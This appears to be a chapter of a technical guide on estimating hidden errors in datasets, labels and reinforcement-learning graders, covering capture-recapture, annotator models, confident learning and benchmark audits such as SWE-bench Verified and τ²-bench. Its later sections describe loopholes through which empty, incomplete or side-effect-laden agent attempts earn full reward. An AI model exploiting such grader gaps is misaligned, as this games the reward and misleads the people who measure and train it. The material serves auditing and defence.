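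The reasoning depends on A's finds being a fair sample of all the defects. They usually aren't, because some defects are harder to see than others and both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. Their finds then overlap too much, so B seems to catch a larger share of the defects than B does, and the estimate of how many remain is too low. Suppose the dataset has 100 defects, 40 of which neither reviewer can recognise. A could still find 40 of the other 60 and B could find 30, with 20 in common. They would again estimate that 10 remain, when the true number is 50.

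El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two equally able inspectors looking for 30 defects. When each inspector had a 72% chance of spotting any given defect, Chapman's estimate was typically correct. They then made some of the defects hard, so that each inspector had only an 8% chance of spotting any one of them. With 10 hard defects, the typical estimate was 27% too low, and with 20 it was 53% too low.

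Real inspections gave similar errors. Briand and colleagues used records of NASA software professionals reading eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. For each document, they estimated the number of defects from every possible pair of inspectors and compared the estimates with the known total. The standard formula was typically 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. With four or more, the best methods came within 20%, and they recommend one called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Scaling up the estimates to correct for the typical error on other documents failed for small teams, because the correction was too large for some documents and too small for others.

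The "known" totals may also be too low. For the NASA documents, they included only defects that people had noticed later in development, so any defect that everyone missed was left out.

Two problems push the estimate up instead. If the reviewers look for different things, their findings overlap less than chance would predict. If they flag sound items, the false alarms seldom match, so they look like defects that only one reviewer could see. Both problems may have affected a check in *PROBE* (2026), a collection of 2,457 reported software bugs. A person and an AI agent each judged whether 100 of the records were correct. The person rejected 12 and the agent 17, but only 6 records were rejected by both. The formula gives an estimate of 34 bad records, of which the two had found 23. If some of the rejections were mistakes, 34 is too high. It also doesn't imply a 34% error rate for the collection,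 because the sample was stratified. The agent rejected 17% of the sample but only 8.5% of the whole collection, so the sample probably contained more than its share of suspicious records.

The formula can be checked against Dong's study of scientific data tables, in which Dong planted a fault in each of 140 tables. A program that compared the tables with their documentation flagged 92 of them, an AI auditor flagged 65, and both flagged 45. From these counts the formula estimates 133 faulty tables, only 5% too low. The number of faulty tables that both methods missed matters more, and the formula puts it at 21 when it was 28. Even this accuracy may be partly luck, because the two methods were good at different faults, which raises the estimate, and both were poor at some faults, which lowers it.

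Capture-recapture is more useful for deciding whether to keep looking than for declaring a dataset clean. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that in most of their 48 simulated settings, using Chapman's estimate to decide whether to reinspect was right more often than never reinspecting, the usual practice. A large estimate of unseen defects is a good reason to continue, but a small one is reassuring only if the reviewers tended to miss different defects.

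### Adding up tests that passed

A team that can't measure a property directly usually relies on several imperfect tests. Suppose 200 of 1,000 datasets have a certain defect. The chance that any one of them is defective before testing, called the *prior*, is 20%. A test catches 60% of the defective datasets and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so 80 defective and 760 sound datasets pass. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that a dataset is defective from 20% to about 9.5% (80 of 840).

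The team then applies a second test with the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it catches 60% of the remaining 80 defective datasets and leaves 32, while 722 of the 760 sound datasets pass. The defective share falls from 9.5% to 32 in 754, or 4.2%. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 840 datasets pass again, the defective share stays at 9.5%, and the second pass adds no evidence.

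The same rule can be written with odds, the number of defective datasets for each sound one. Each independent pass multiplies the odds by

(1 − sensitivity)/(1 − false alarm rate)

which here is 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. A test that catches only a tenth of the defects with the same false alarm rate multiplies them by 0.95, so passing it hardly matters.

Most real tests are only partly independent of each other, and asking the same AI model again is close to repeating the same test. Dong had an auditor read each program eight times. At a sensitivity of 10.7% per reading, eight independent readings would have caught about 60% of the faulty programs. The actual readings caught 30% and also flagged 16% of the correct programs. Mahmud asked models for five separate verdicts on each design. All five verdicts were the same for 93 to 94% of the designs, and majority voting did not improve accuracy.

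Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from three companies to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers summarise such overlap as an effective number of judges:

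effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In another panel, five smaller models each judged with two different prompts, which made ten judges. Their *ρ* was 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an even lower figure for nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the gap is too large for a team to treat a unanimous panel as proof.

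The errors also overlap with those of the system under review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The judge therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. A company that checks its model's output with another of its own models is likely to miss the mistakes both models make.

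Adding a different kind of test usually helps more than adding another copy of the same one, provided each test is good enough at something. In Dong's study of data tables, the program found 65.7% of the faults and the AI auditor 46.4%, but together they found 80%. The auditor caught mixed-up units by reasoning about what the numbers meant, while only the program detected duplicated rows. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models had few errors in common, though a mixed panel still scored slightly below the three strongest models on one of their two datasets.

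A clean random sample enters the same calculation as a negative result from one more test. The test's sensitivity is the chance that the sample includes an affected item, and it has no false alarms if a reviewer confirms every find. With a 20% prior, 36 clean items reduce the chance of a defect to 1.2% if it would affect 8% of items, and to 19.9% if it would affect 0.01%.

The prior is often a guess, and it affects the result considerably. With a prior of 50% instead of 20%, the two independent tests above leave a 15% chance of a defect rather than 4.2%. A team that has written "unknown" in the likelihood column of its inventory can run the calculation with several priors. If the result is acceptable only with the lowest prior, the team needs a better test or a larger sample.

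## Finding wrong labels without the right answers

Someone reading a sample can spot wrong labels only if they know the right ones. A team that doesn't know them can still estimate how many labels are wrong, and which ones, by checking where labels conflict with each other or with the predictions of a model trained on them.

### When several people label the same item

If two radiologists label the same scans "tumour" or "no tumour" by tossing coins, they will agree on half of them. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

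κ = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of items on which two annotators agree. *C* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Suppose each radiologist is right on 90% of scans, whether or not there is a tumour, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 81% of the scans and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If half the scans show a tumour, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% do, each radiologist answers "no tumour" 86% of the time, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25. On a common scale, the first result is "substantial" and the second is "fair", although the radiologists are equally accurate in both cases. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) also warns about this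 effect, but its figure for the same case, −0.053, comes from confusing accuracy with agreement.

A high kappa can mislead as well. For a yes-or-no label, exactly one annotator is wrong whenever two disagree, so

average error rate = half the disagreement rate + share of items where both are wrong

The radiologists disagree on 18% of scans, so their average error rate is at least 9%. Scans that they both get wrong add to that rate. These would add 1 percentage point if the radiologists' mistakes were independent, but the actual amount can't be worked out from their answers alone. Two annotators who always gave the wrong answer would have a kappa of 1. Annotators commonly share some of their mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same difficult names.

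### Estimating each annotator's error rate

With a third annotator, it becomes possible to work out how accurate each one is, provided their errors are independent. Let *a*₁ be the first annotator's accuracy on a yes-or-no label and let *b*₁ = 2*a*₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If the first two annotators agree on a share *A*₁₂ of the items, then

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *b*₁*b*₂

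and the same holds for the other two pairs. Suppose the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the items. The three products are then 0.48 (*b*₁*b*₂), 0.32 (*b*₁*b*₃) and 0.24 (*b*₂*b*₃). Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *b*₁² = 0.64, so *b*₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. Nobody needed a single correct answer, only the assumption that the annotators do better than guessing.

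Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the general problem, with any number of categories and different error rates for each. They wanted to combine patient records taken by several doctors. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the usual procedure:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
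2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each category is, and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 can overrule the majority. Take an example with numbers from Passonneau and Carpenter, applied here to comments on a website, of which 20% are abusive. Ann calls 75% of abusive comments abusive, but also 40% of harmless ones. For Ben the figures are 65% and 30%, and for Cat, 90% and 20%. Ann and Ben call a certain comment abusive, and Cat calls it harmless. The program multiplies how common each category is by the chance of getting these three answers:

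- abusive: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The comment is therefore harmless with a probability of 0.0768/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 89%, despite the two votes against it. The probability is this high because Ann and Ben raise many false alarms and abusive comments are rare. An annotator who labels at random doesn't affect the result, because their answers are equally likely whether the comment is abusive or harmless.

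Passonneau and Carpenter collected labels from up to 25 crowd workers per sentence for 45 English words, then used the model to decide which sense of the word each sentence contained. The model labeled most sentences with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the data cost less than half as much. But the certainty comes from the model, so it would be just as high if most workers had misread the same definition.

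The method's weak point is its assumption that annotators' answers are independent given the true label, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states formally. Suppose the three annotators in the first example are as accurate as before on 90% of the items but all make the same mistake on the other 10%. Their real accuracies drop to 81%, 72% and 63%. But they agree more often, so the calculation now gives 90%, 83% and 74%, which makes them look slightly better than before.

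### Confident learning

Many datasets have only one label per item, so there is no second annotator's label to compare it with. A model can take the place of the second annotator if it has not seen the label it is checking. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) develops this idea into a general method of the same name.

The engineer splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and has it predict the labels of the fourth. After four rounds, each holding out a different part, every item has an *out-of-sample* prediction, which is a set of probabilities from a model that was not trained on that item.

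Next, the engineer sets a threshold for each class. MIT's course notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* explain the method with pictures of dogs, foxes and cows. Suppose the model gives pictures labelled "dog" an average probability of 0.9 for dog, and pictures labelled "fox" an average of 0.6 for fox. These averages become the thresholds. A picture labelled "dog" that gets 0.65 for fox is then a likely fox, because it scores above the average for pictures labelled "fox". A picture that gets 0.65 for dog and 0.3 for fox passes neither threshold, so the engineer leaves it out of the count. Separate thresholds are useful because models are often more confident about some classes than others.

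The engineer then counts the pictures in a table of given labels against likely ones. With invented numbers, for 120 pictures labelled "dog", 60 labelled "fox" and 50 labelled "cow":

| Given label | Likely dog | Likely fox | Likely cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Fox | 6 | 44 | 0 |
| Cow | 1 | 0 | 49 |

The first row includes only 100 of the 120 pictures labelled "dog", so the engineer scales it up by 1.2, which gives an estimated 12 foxes among the 120. Doing the same for the other rows gives about 20 wrong labels out of 230, or 9%. The program can then flag that many pictures, starting with those where the model most strongly favours another label.

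Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied this to ten well-known datasets and had five crowd workers review each flagged item that was checked. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, including 2,916 of the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The true figures are probably higher, since nobody checked the items the program didn't flag.

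The workers confirmed only 51% of the flags on average. This share is the method's *precision*, and it ranged from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with very few errors, to 90% for a set of sound recordings. A team that deleted every flagged item without checking it would lose a lot of good data, probably including the unusual examples that are most useful for training. One false alarm was a cockpit view of a runway, correctly labelled "airplane".

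Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the item's true class. It allows for leopards being mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but it treats every picture of a leopard as equally likely to be mislabeled "jaguar". Annotators make more mistakes on blurred or odd pictures, where a model's predictions are also least reliable.

### Labels that a finished model has memorised

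Sometimes an auditor has only a finished model and its training data, and can't train more models. Looking for items with a high loss can then miss wrong labels, because a large network that goes over the data many times eventually memorises them. An item's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the item's label. Early in training, a cat labelled "dog" might get *p* = 0.05 and a loss of 3.0. Once the network has memorised the label, *p* is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01, which is as low as the loss on a correctly labelled item.

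Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, look at the *gradient* instead, which specifies how each weight should change to make the item's label more probable. In each layer, the gradient combines the signals that the picture produces with an error signal that depends on the label. Memorising the label shrinks the error signal and therefore the whole gradient, but it has much less effect on the pattern of which weights would change most. When a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the gradient combines a cat's signals with a dog's error signal, so its pattern is typical of neither class.

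To compare patterns, the auditor ignores the sign of each number in the gradient and divides by the total so that the numbers sum to 1. Li and colleagues call the result the item's *gradient allocation*. The auditor averages it over all items with the same given label, then applies a *label-swap test* to each item:

1. Find the other class whose average is most like the item's allocation. For the mislabelled cat, this is usually "cat".
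2. Recalculate the allocation as if that class were the label.
3. For each of the two labels, measure how much better the allocation fits the average for that label than the average for any other class.
4. Flag the item if the new label scores higher than the given one.

The share of items the test flags is its estimate of the error rate. The auditor doesn't need correct labels and doesn't have to choose a threshold.

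Li and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used labels from human annotators and treated the dataset's original labels as the truth. In the worst set of human labels, 40.2% were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, an image model had memorised 99% of the wrong labels. The test still caught 72% of them, and 97% of its flags were correct. When they removed the flagged items and trained again, accuracy on new pictures rose from 72.1% to 89.1%. Removing the same number of random items made almost no difference.

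Here are the results for one type of model after 40 passes, on samples of 5,000 training items. All figures are percentages.

| Labels | Really wrong | Model's prediction differs from label | Flagged by confident learning | Flagged by label-swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one human annotator per picture | 16.5 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
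| CIFAR-10, a fifth of labels changed at random | 20.3 | 0.2 | 20.5 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 39.4 | 0.6 | 34.3 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), human labels | 41.3 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 19.2 |

The label-swap test took 14 seconds. Confident learning was usually more accurate, but it needed four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes.

A simpler option for a team that trains its own model is to save a copy early in training. After two passes, the model in the fourth row disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, almost exactly the true error rate, because it had not yet memorised the wrong ones. An early copy can also mislead by disagreeing with correct labels it hasn't learned yet. On CIFAR-100 with the original labels, it disagreed with 8.8% of them.

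### What the reading means

The readings in the last column are too low for a reason that applies to any method that flags items. Suppose a share *ρ* of *N* labels is wrong. A test with sensitivity *s* catches *ρNs* of them. These correct flags make up a share *P* of all flags, where *P* is the precision, so the test raises *ρNs*/*P* flags in total. Dividing by *N* gives

reading = *ρ* × *s*/*P*

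With 40.2% of labels wrong, a test with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a precision of 0.97 flags about 30% of all labels (0.402 × 0.72/0.97). This is below the true error rate because the wrong labels it misses outnumber the good labels it flags.

The share of items flagged equals the true error rate whenever sensitivity equals precision, even if both are poor. On a set of food photographs labelled by web search, confident learning flagged 19.8% of the items when 19.2% were wrong. But its precision was only 0.46, so by the formula its sensitivity was about 0.48, which means that more than half of its flags were false alarms and it missed more than half of the wrong labels. A good estimate of the error rate is therefore not evidence that a method has found the right items.

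An auditor can correct a reading by multiplying it by *P*/*s*. Precision is fairly easy to measure by checking a sample of the flags. Sensitivity is harder to measure, and planting faults overestimates it here too. By the same formula, the label-swap test caught about 94% of the labels that Li and colleagues changed at random, but only about 68% of one annotator's real mistakes. A random change might label a cat as a truck, whereas people tend to confuse cats with dogs.

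The test does worst when classes are similar or pictures are unclear. On CIFAR-100, it caught 28% of the mistakes between related classes, such as two kinds of tree, and 54% of other mistakes. In another set of human labels, it caught 11 to 18% of the errors on pictures that many people had found hard, and 39% of the errors on other pictures.

The test worked even less well on text. On three language tasks with about 40% of the labels changed at random, it usually flagged only 1 to 12% of the items once the models had memorised them. A low reading from a finished model is therefore no reason to trust the labels in a text dataset. All three were classification tasks with a handful of possible labels, so the results are weak evidence about the long written examples that developers use to fine-tune chatbots.

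### Errors that fit the pattern

All of these methods look for labels that conflict with something, such as another annotator's label or the pattern in the rest of the data. If all the annotators follow a guideline to label wolves as dogs, there is no conflict to find. The annotators agree, every model learns to label wolves as dogs, and the average gradient for "dog" includes the wolves.

Northcutt and colleagues looked at the test items whose labels they had corrected, and found that larger image models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger, more capable models had learned the annotators' habits, so they would be worse at exposing errors the annotators shared. Checking every label against written definitions, as in the RVL-CDIP audit, can expose a shared error. A cheaper way to expose one is to get the true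 answer for a small random sample from a source the annotators didn't use, such as biopsies.

Some items have no single right label. For about half of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, the crowd workers said the picture matched both the given label and the suggested one, said it matched neither, or disagreed with each other, so their answers didn't provide a single replacement. Northcutt and colleagues had earlier estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles carried the label "projectile", which is also correct because a missile is a projectile. These are faults in the list of categories, and correcting labels one by one won't fix them.

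Deliberate mislabelling is a separate danger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) found that audits can do poorly against it when they rely on a model trained on the suspect labels.

### When no fact settles the matter

Developers also train chatbots on *preference labels*, in which people choose the better of two replies or score a single reply. They often use these labels to train a *reward model*, a model that predicts what people would prefer. No objective test shows whether a reply is tactful, so two people can disagree without either being wrong. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even experts who rated the safety of mental-health chatbots disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks, not because they were careless.

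Methods designed for factual labels can do harm when annotators value different things. The Dawid–Skene model would treat a minority who value bluntness as inaccurate annotators and reduce their influence. Majority voting has a similar effect, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that it can under-represent some social groups. But pooling everyone's labels without recording what each person valued also causes problems. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

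Without knowing the right answer, researchers can still test whether the same person would give a preference label again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent scores in two public datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. One person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to the same request in other words. When an annotator scored two requests that the researchers judged equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

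The inconsistency affected the results. Annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. For 18.6% of requests, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

That doesn't prove the reversed verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent without thinking hard, which may explain part of the 13 points. The evidence on wording also comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged just three of those pairs to be equivalent. They did not test whether leaving those annotators out produces a better reward model. Still, if almost a fifth of the verdicts depend on which annotators a team keeps, the team should know this before training on those verdicts, and it can find out with little extra work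 by showing annotators a few items twice.

Repeating items won't reveal annotators who consistently answer a different question from the one intended. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, both can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, among other checks.

### Whether human labels come from humans

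Teams that pay for human labels usually assume that a human produced them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) tested this assumption in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people.

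The researchers could not directly observe who had written each summary, so they trained a classifier on summaries people wrote for the same task before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of the held-out test summaries. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as machine-written at a stricter cut-off of 98% probability.

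The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier never used. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Of 13 summaries that included pasted text but shared little wording with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as machine-written. The two kinds of evidence therefore support each other. With so few summaries, though, even the stricter estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so the rate may be lower for other tasks.

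A larger study the following month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of workers on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers, used a language model for the same task. In a second experiment, telling workers not to use one and showing the text as an image cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whose speed or pasted text showed they had used a model admitted it.

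The newest figures for AI use by survey participants differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute opinion survey about drones in mid-2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. This flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). They had no ground truth, and their method would have missed anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer without admitting it. About 40% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 49 independent people. The lower figure for Prolific does not show that AI use there has fallen since 2023, because the task and the detection method were both different.

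When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Many researchers may not be noticing the problem. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers had seen machine-written answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%.

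All three experiments measured writing, but much labelling is done by clicking one of a few options, which leaves no text to analyse. In the drone survey, suspected AI users did worse than others on a multiple-choice comprehension question that the leading chatbots answer easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the open questions and clicked carelessly on the rest. If so, labels made by clicking may come from humans but still be of poor quality.

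Labels copied from a model also undermine the methods that compare annotators. Suppose two people each label yes-or-no items with 80% accuracy and independent errors, and the two answers are equally common. They agree on 68% of the items, which gives a kappa of 0.36. Now suppose each takes a random half of their labels from the same chatbot, which is also 80% accurate and whose errors are independent of theirs. Their accuracy stays the same, but they now agree on 76% of the items and kappa rises to 0.52. The team might conclude that the labels had improved.

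Label checks by crowd workers have the same weakness. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used Mechanical Turk to confirm the errors they found in 2021, before chatbots were widely available. A team repeating their study there today would first have to establish that people, rather than chatbots, were doing the checking.

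## Testing the graders that reward a model

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers in place of a human annotator. A wrong label corrupts one training example, but a faulty grader can misjudge every attempt at its task, and a model may make hundreds of attempts. A grader produces a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one.

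In a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt with the rest of the group by computing its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, but the grader rejects both for their formatting and accepts one wrong attempt. Only the wrong attempt has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely and the correct ones less likely.

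The same grading mistakes distort evaluation, where false positives make a model look better than it is and false negatives make it look worse. Using one grader for both training and evaluation hides its mistakes, just as taking training labels and evaluation questions from the same labellers hides theirs.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from 58 studies that some kinds of grader are usually too strict and others too lenient. When programs that compare a final answer with a stored one make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers, for example because the model wrote "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". Language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6%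 of the wrong ones. Software tests often accept wrong programs because a handful of tests can't cover everything a program should do.

### Six checks for a grader

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a system in which AI agents write graders for tasks that have none. To judge these graders they needed existing ones they could trust, so they first tested the official graders of several benchmarks. They used *candidates*, which are attempts made for the test, mostly by altering a known solution. In a convenient order, the checks are:

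1. The reference solution, which comes with the task, must pass.
2. An empty attempt, in which the agent does nothing, must fail.
3. Planted faults must fail. These are copies of the reference solution with, for example, one step missing or one value slightly wrong. Copies with a harmless change must still pass.
4. If someone deletes any one check from the grader, at least one candidate must expose the deletion by getting a different verdict.
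5. Three runs on the same candidates must give the same verdicts.
6. A person must examine every verdict that contradicts the expected one, and decide whether the candidate or the grader is at fault.

Terminal-Bench has agents work at a computer's command line. On 22 of its 66 tasks, the reference solution failed the official tests, and on 11 more the run gave no verdict or the environment would not build. The researchers treated these as problems with their own set-up and excluded the tasks. A team that trains on such tasks should also exclude them until it has fixed them, since a model is unlikely to earn a reward where the reference solution can't.

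The empty attempt exposed a different problem in τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and bank customers by changing records in a database. The reference solution changes nothing on 24 of the 146 tasks, and on 23 of those, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33 tasks, the graders rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one planted fault. They caught only about 53% of the faults on those tasks.

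DeepSWE is a set of long programming tasks with handwritten graders, which Zhang and colleagues considered the strongest they examined. They removed one part of each reference solution at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks (34%), at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. That figure may be slightly high, because they counted every part as necessary. When they removed single lines instead, incomplete solutions got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. The 34% could also be too low, because subtler faults than a missing part may pass more often.

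A team can test whether its planted faults exercise a grader's checks by deleting a check and seeing whether any verdict changes. Suppose a grader checks that a refund has the right amount and goes to the right customer. If every planted fault has a wrong amount, the customer check could be broken unnoticed. Deleting that check would change no verdict, so the team would know to plant a refund to the wrong customer.

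Repeated runs matter most when the grader is a language model. In the MCP-Atlas benchmark, one model judges the answers to all 500 tasks. It gave different verdicts on 72 tasks when run twice on identical input with its randomness setting at zero. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

The results on Terminal-Bench show why a person has to settle the contradictions. The researchers altered the reference solutions to make 133 candidates, for example by corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but only 10 of these were real failures of the tests, because the other 34 still met every requirement of the task. Counting all 44 as failures would have put the tests' miss rate at a third.

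### Saving the reviewer's time

In another audit, an AI agent reported 723 suspected defects in the graders for 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. A second agent tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. Zhang and colleagues ran examples for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 defects, refuted 2 and left most of the rest undecided. Filtering reports this way saves a lot of reading but may discard real defects.

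Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for this trade-off. They were studying AI-written solutions to hard mathematical problems, but it works equally well for reports of defects. Suppose a share *p* of the reports is real, and a filter discards a share *d* of the false reports and a share *m* of the real ones. For each real defect found, a person must read

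1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(*p*(1 − *m*))

reports. If 5% of the reports are real and there is no filter, this comes to 20. A filter that discards 80% of the false reports and 5% of the real ones reduces it to 5, but one real defect in twenty then disappears unread. Nie and colleagues recommend setting a low limit on *m* first, then making *d* as large as possible. In their experiments, they had a model propose specific errors and then check each proposal separately. Compared with having the model vote repeatedly on whole solutions, this cut the number of wrong solutions that people had to read by 46% on average.

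### When an agent does too much

Most planted faults leave something out or get a value wrong, but an agent can also do the task correctly and change something it wasn't asked to. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, planted both kinds of fault in the benchmarks AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which has tasks in business software. The graders caught every omission and wrong value that spoiled the result but accepted some unrequested changes.

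In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. The grader accepted a run that sent the same request twice, because no test counted the requests. Abrich confirmed six such false positives, all from two kinds of task. After one line was added to each grader to count the new records, the graders rejected all six and still accepted every correct run. In WorkArena, graders that checked only after the agent had submitted a form passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in an unrequested field.

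Abrich designed the faults after reading the graders' code, so these numbers don't show how common such gaps are. But three published projects report training models on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the payment task. A duplicate request in that task would earn the same reward as a correct run, so training would not discourage it.

### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench (2023) is the best-documented example of how hard it is to get graders right. Its tasks come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to check the fix they accepted, not every fix that would work.

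In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people judging each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that they flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that OpenAI discarded 68.3% for one fault or another. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. Partly because of the screening, the research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed.

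By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

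- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix with another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description explained a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

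Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is well above Epoch AI's range even if the 362 unaudited tasks have no defects. A model that can't guess the hidden requirements could therefore score at most about 83.6%. The best models scored close to this limit, but OpenAI found signs that some had seen solutions in training, which may have raised their scores.

OpenAI's choice of tasks affected which defects it could find. A model often fails a task whose tests are too strict, so such tasks would be common among the 138. Tasks whose tests are too lenient are easier to pass, so most of them were probably among the other 362. A separate study, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found 26 tasks in the full set whose tests accepted wrong fixes.

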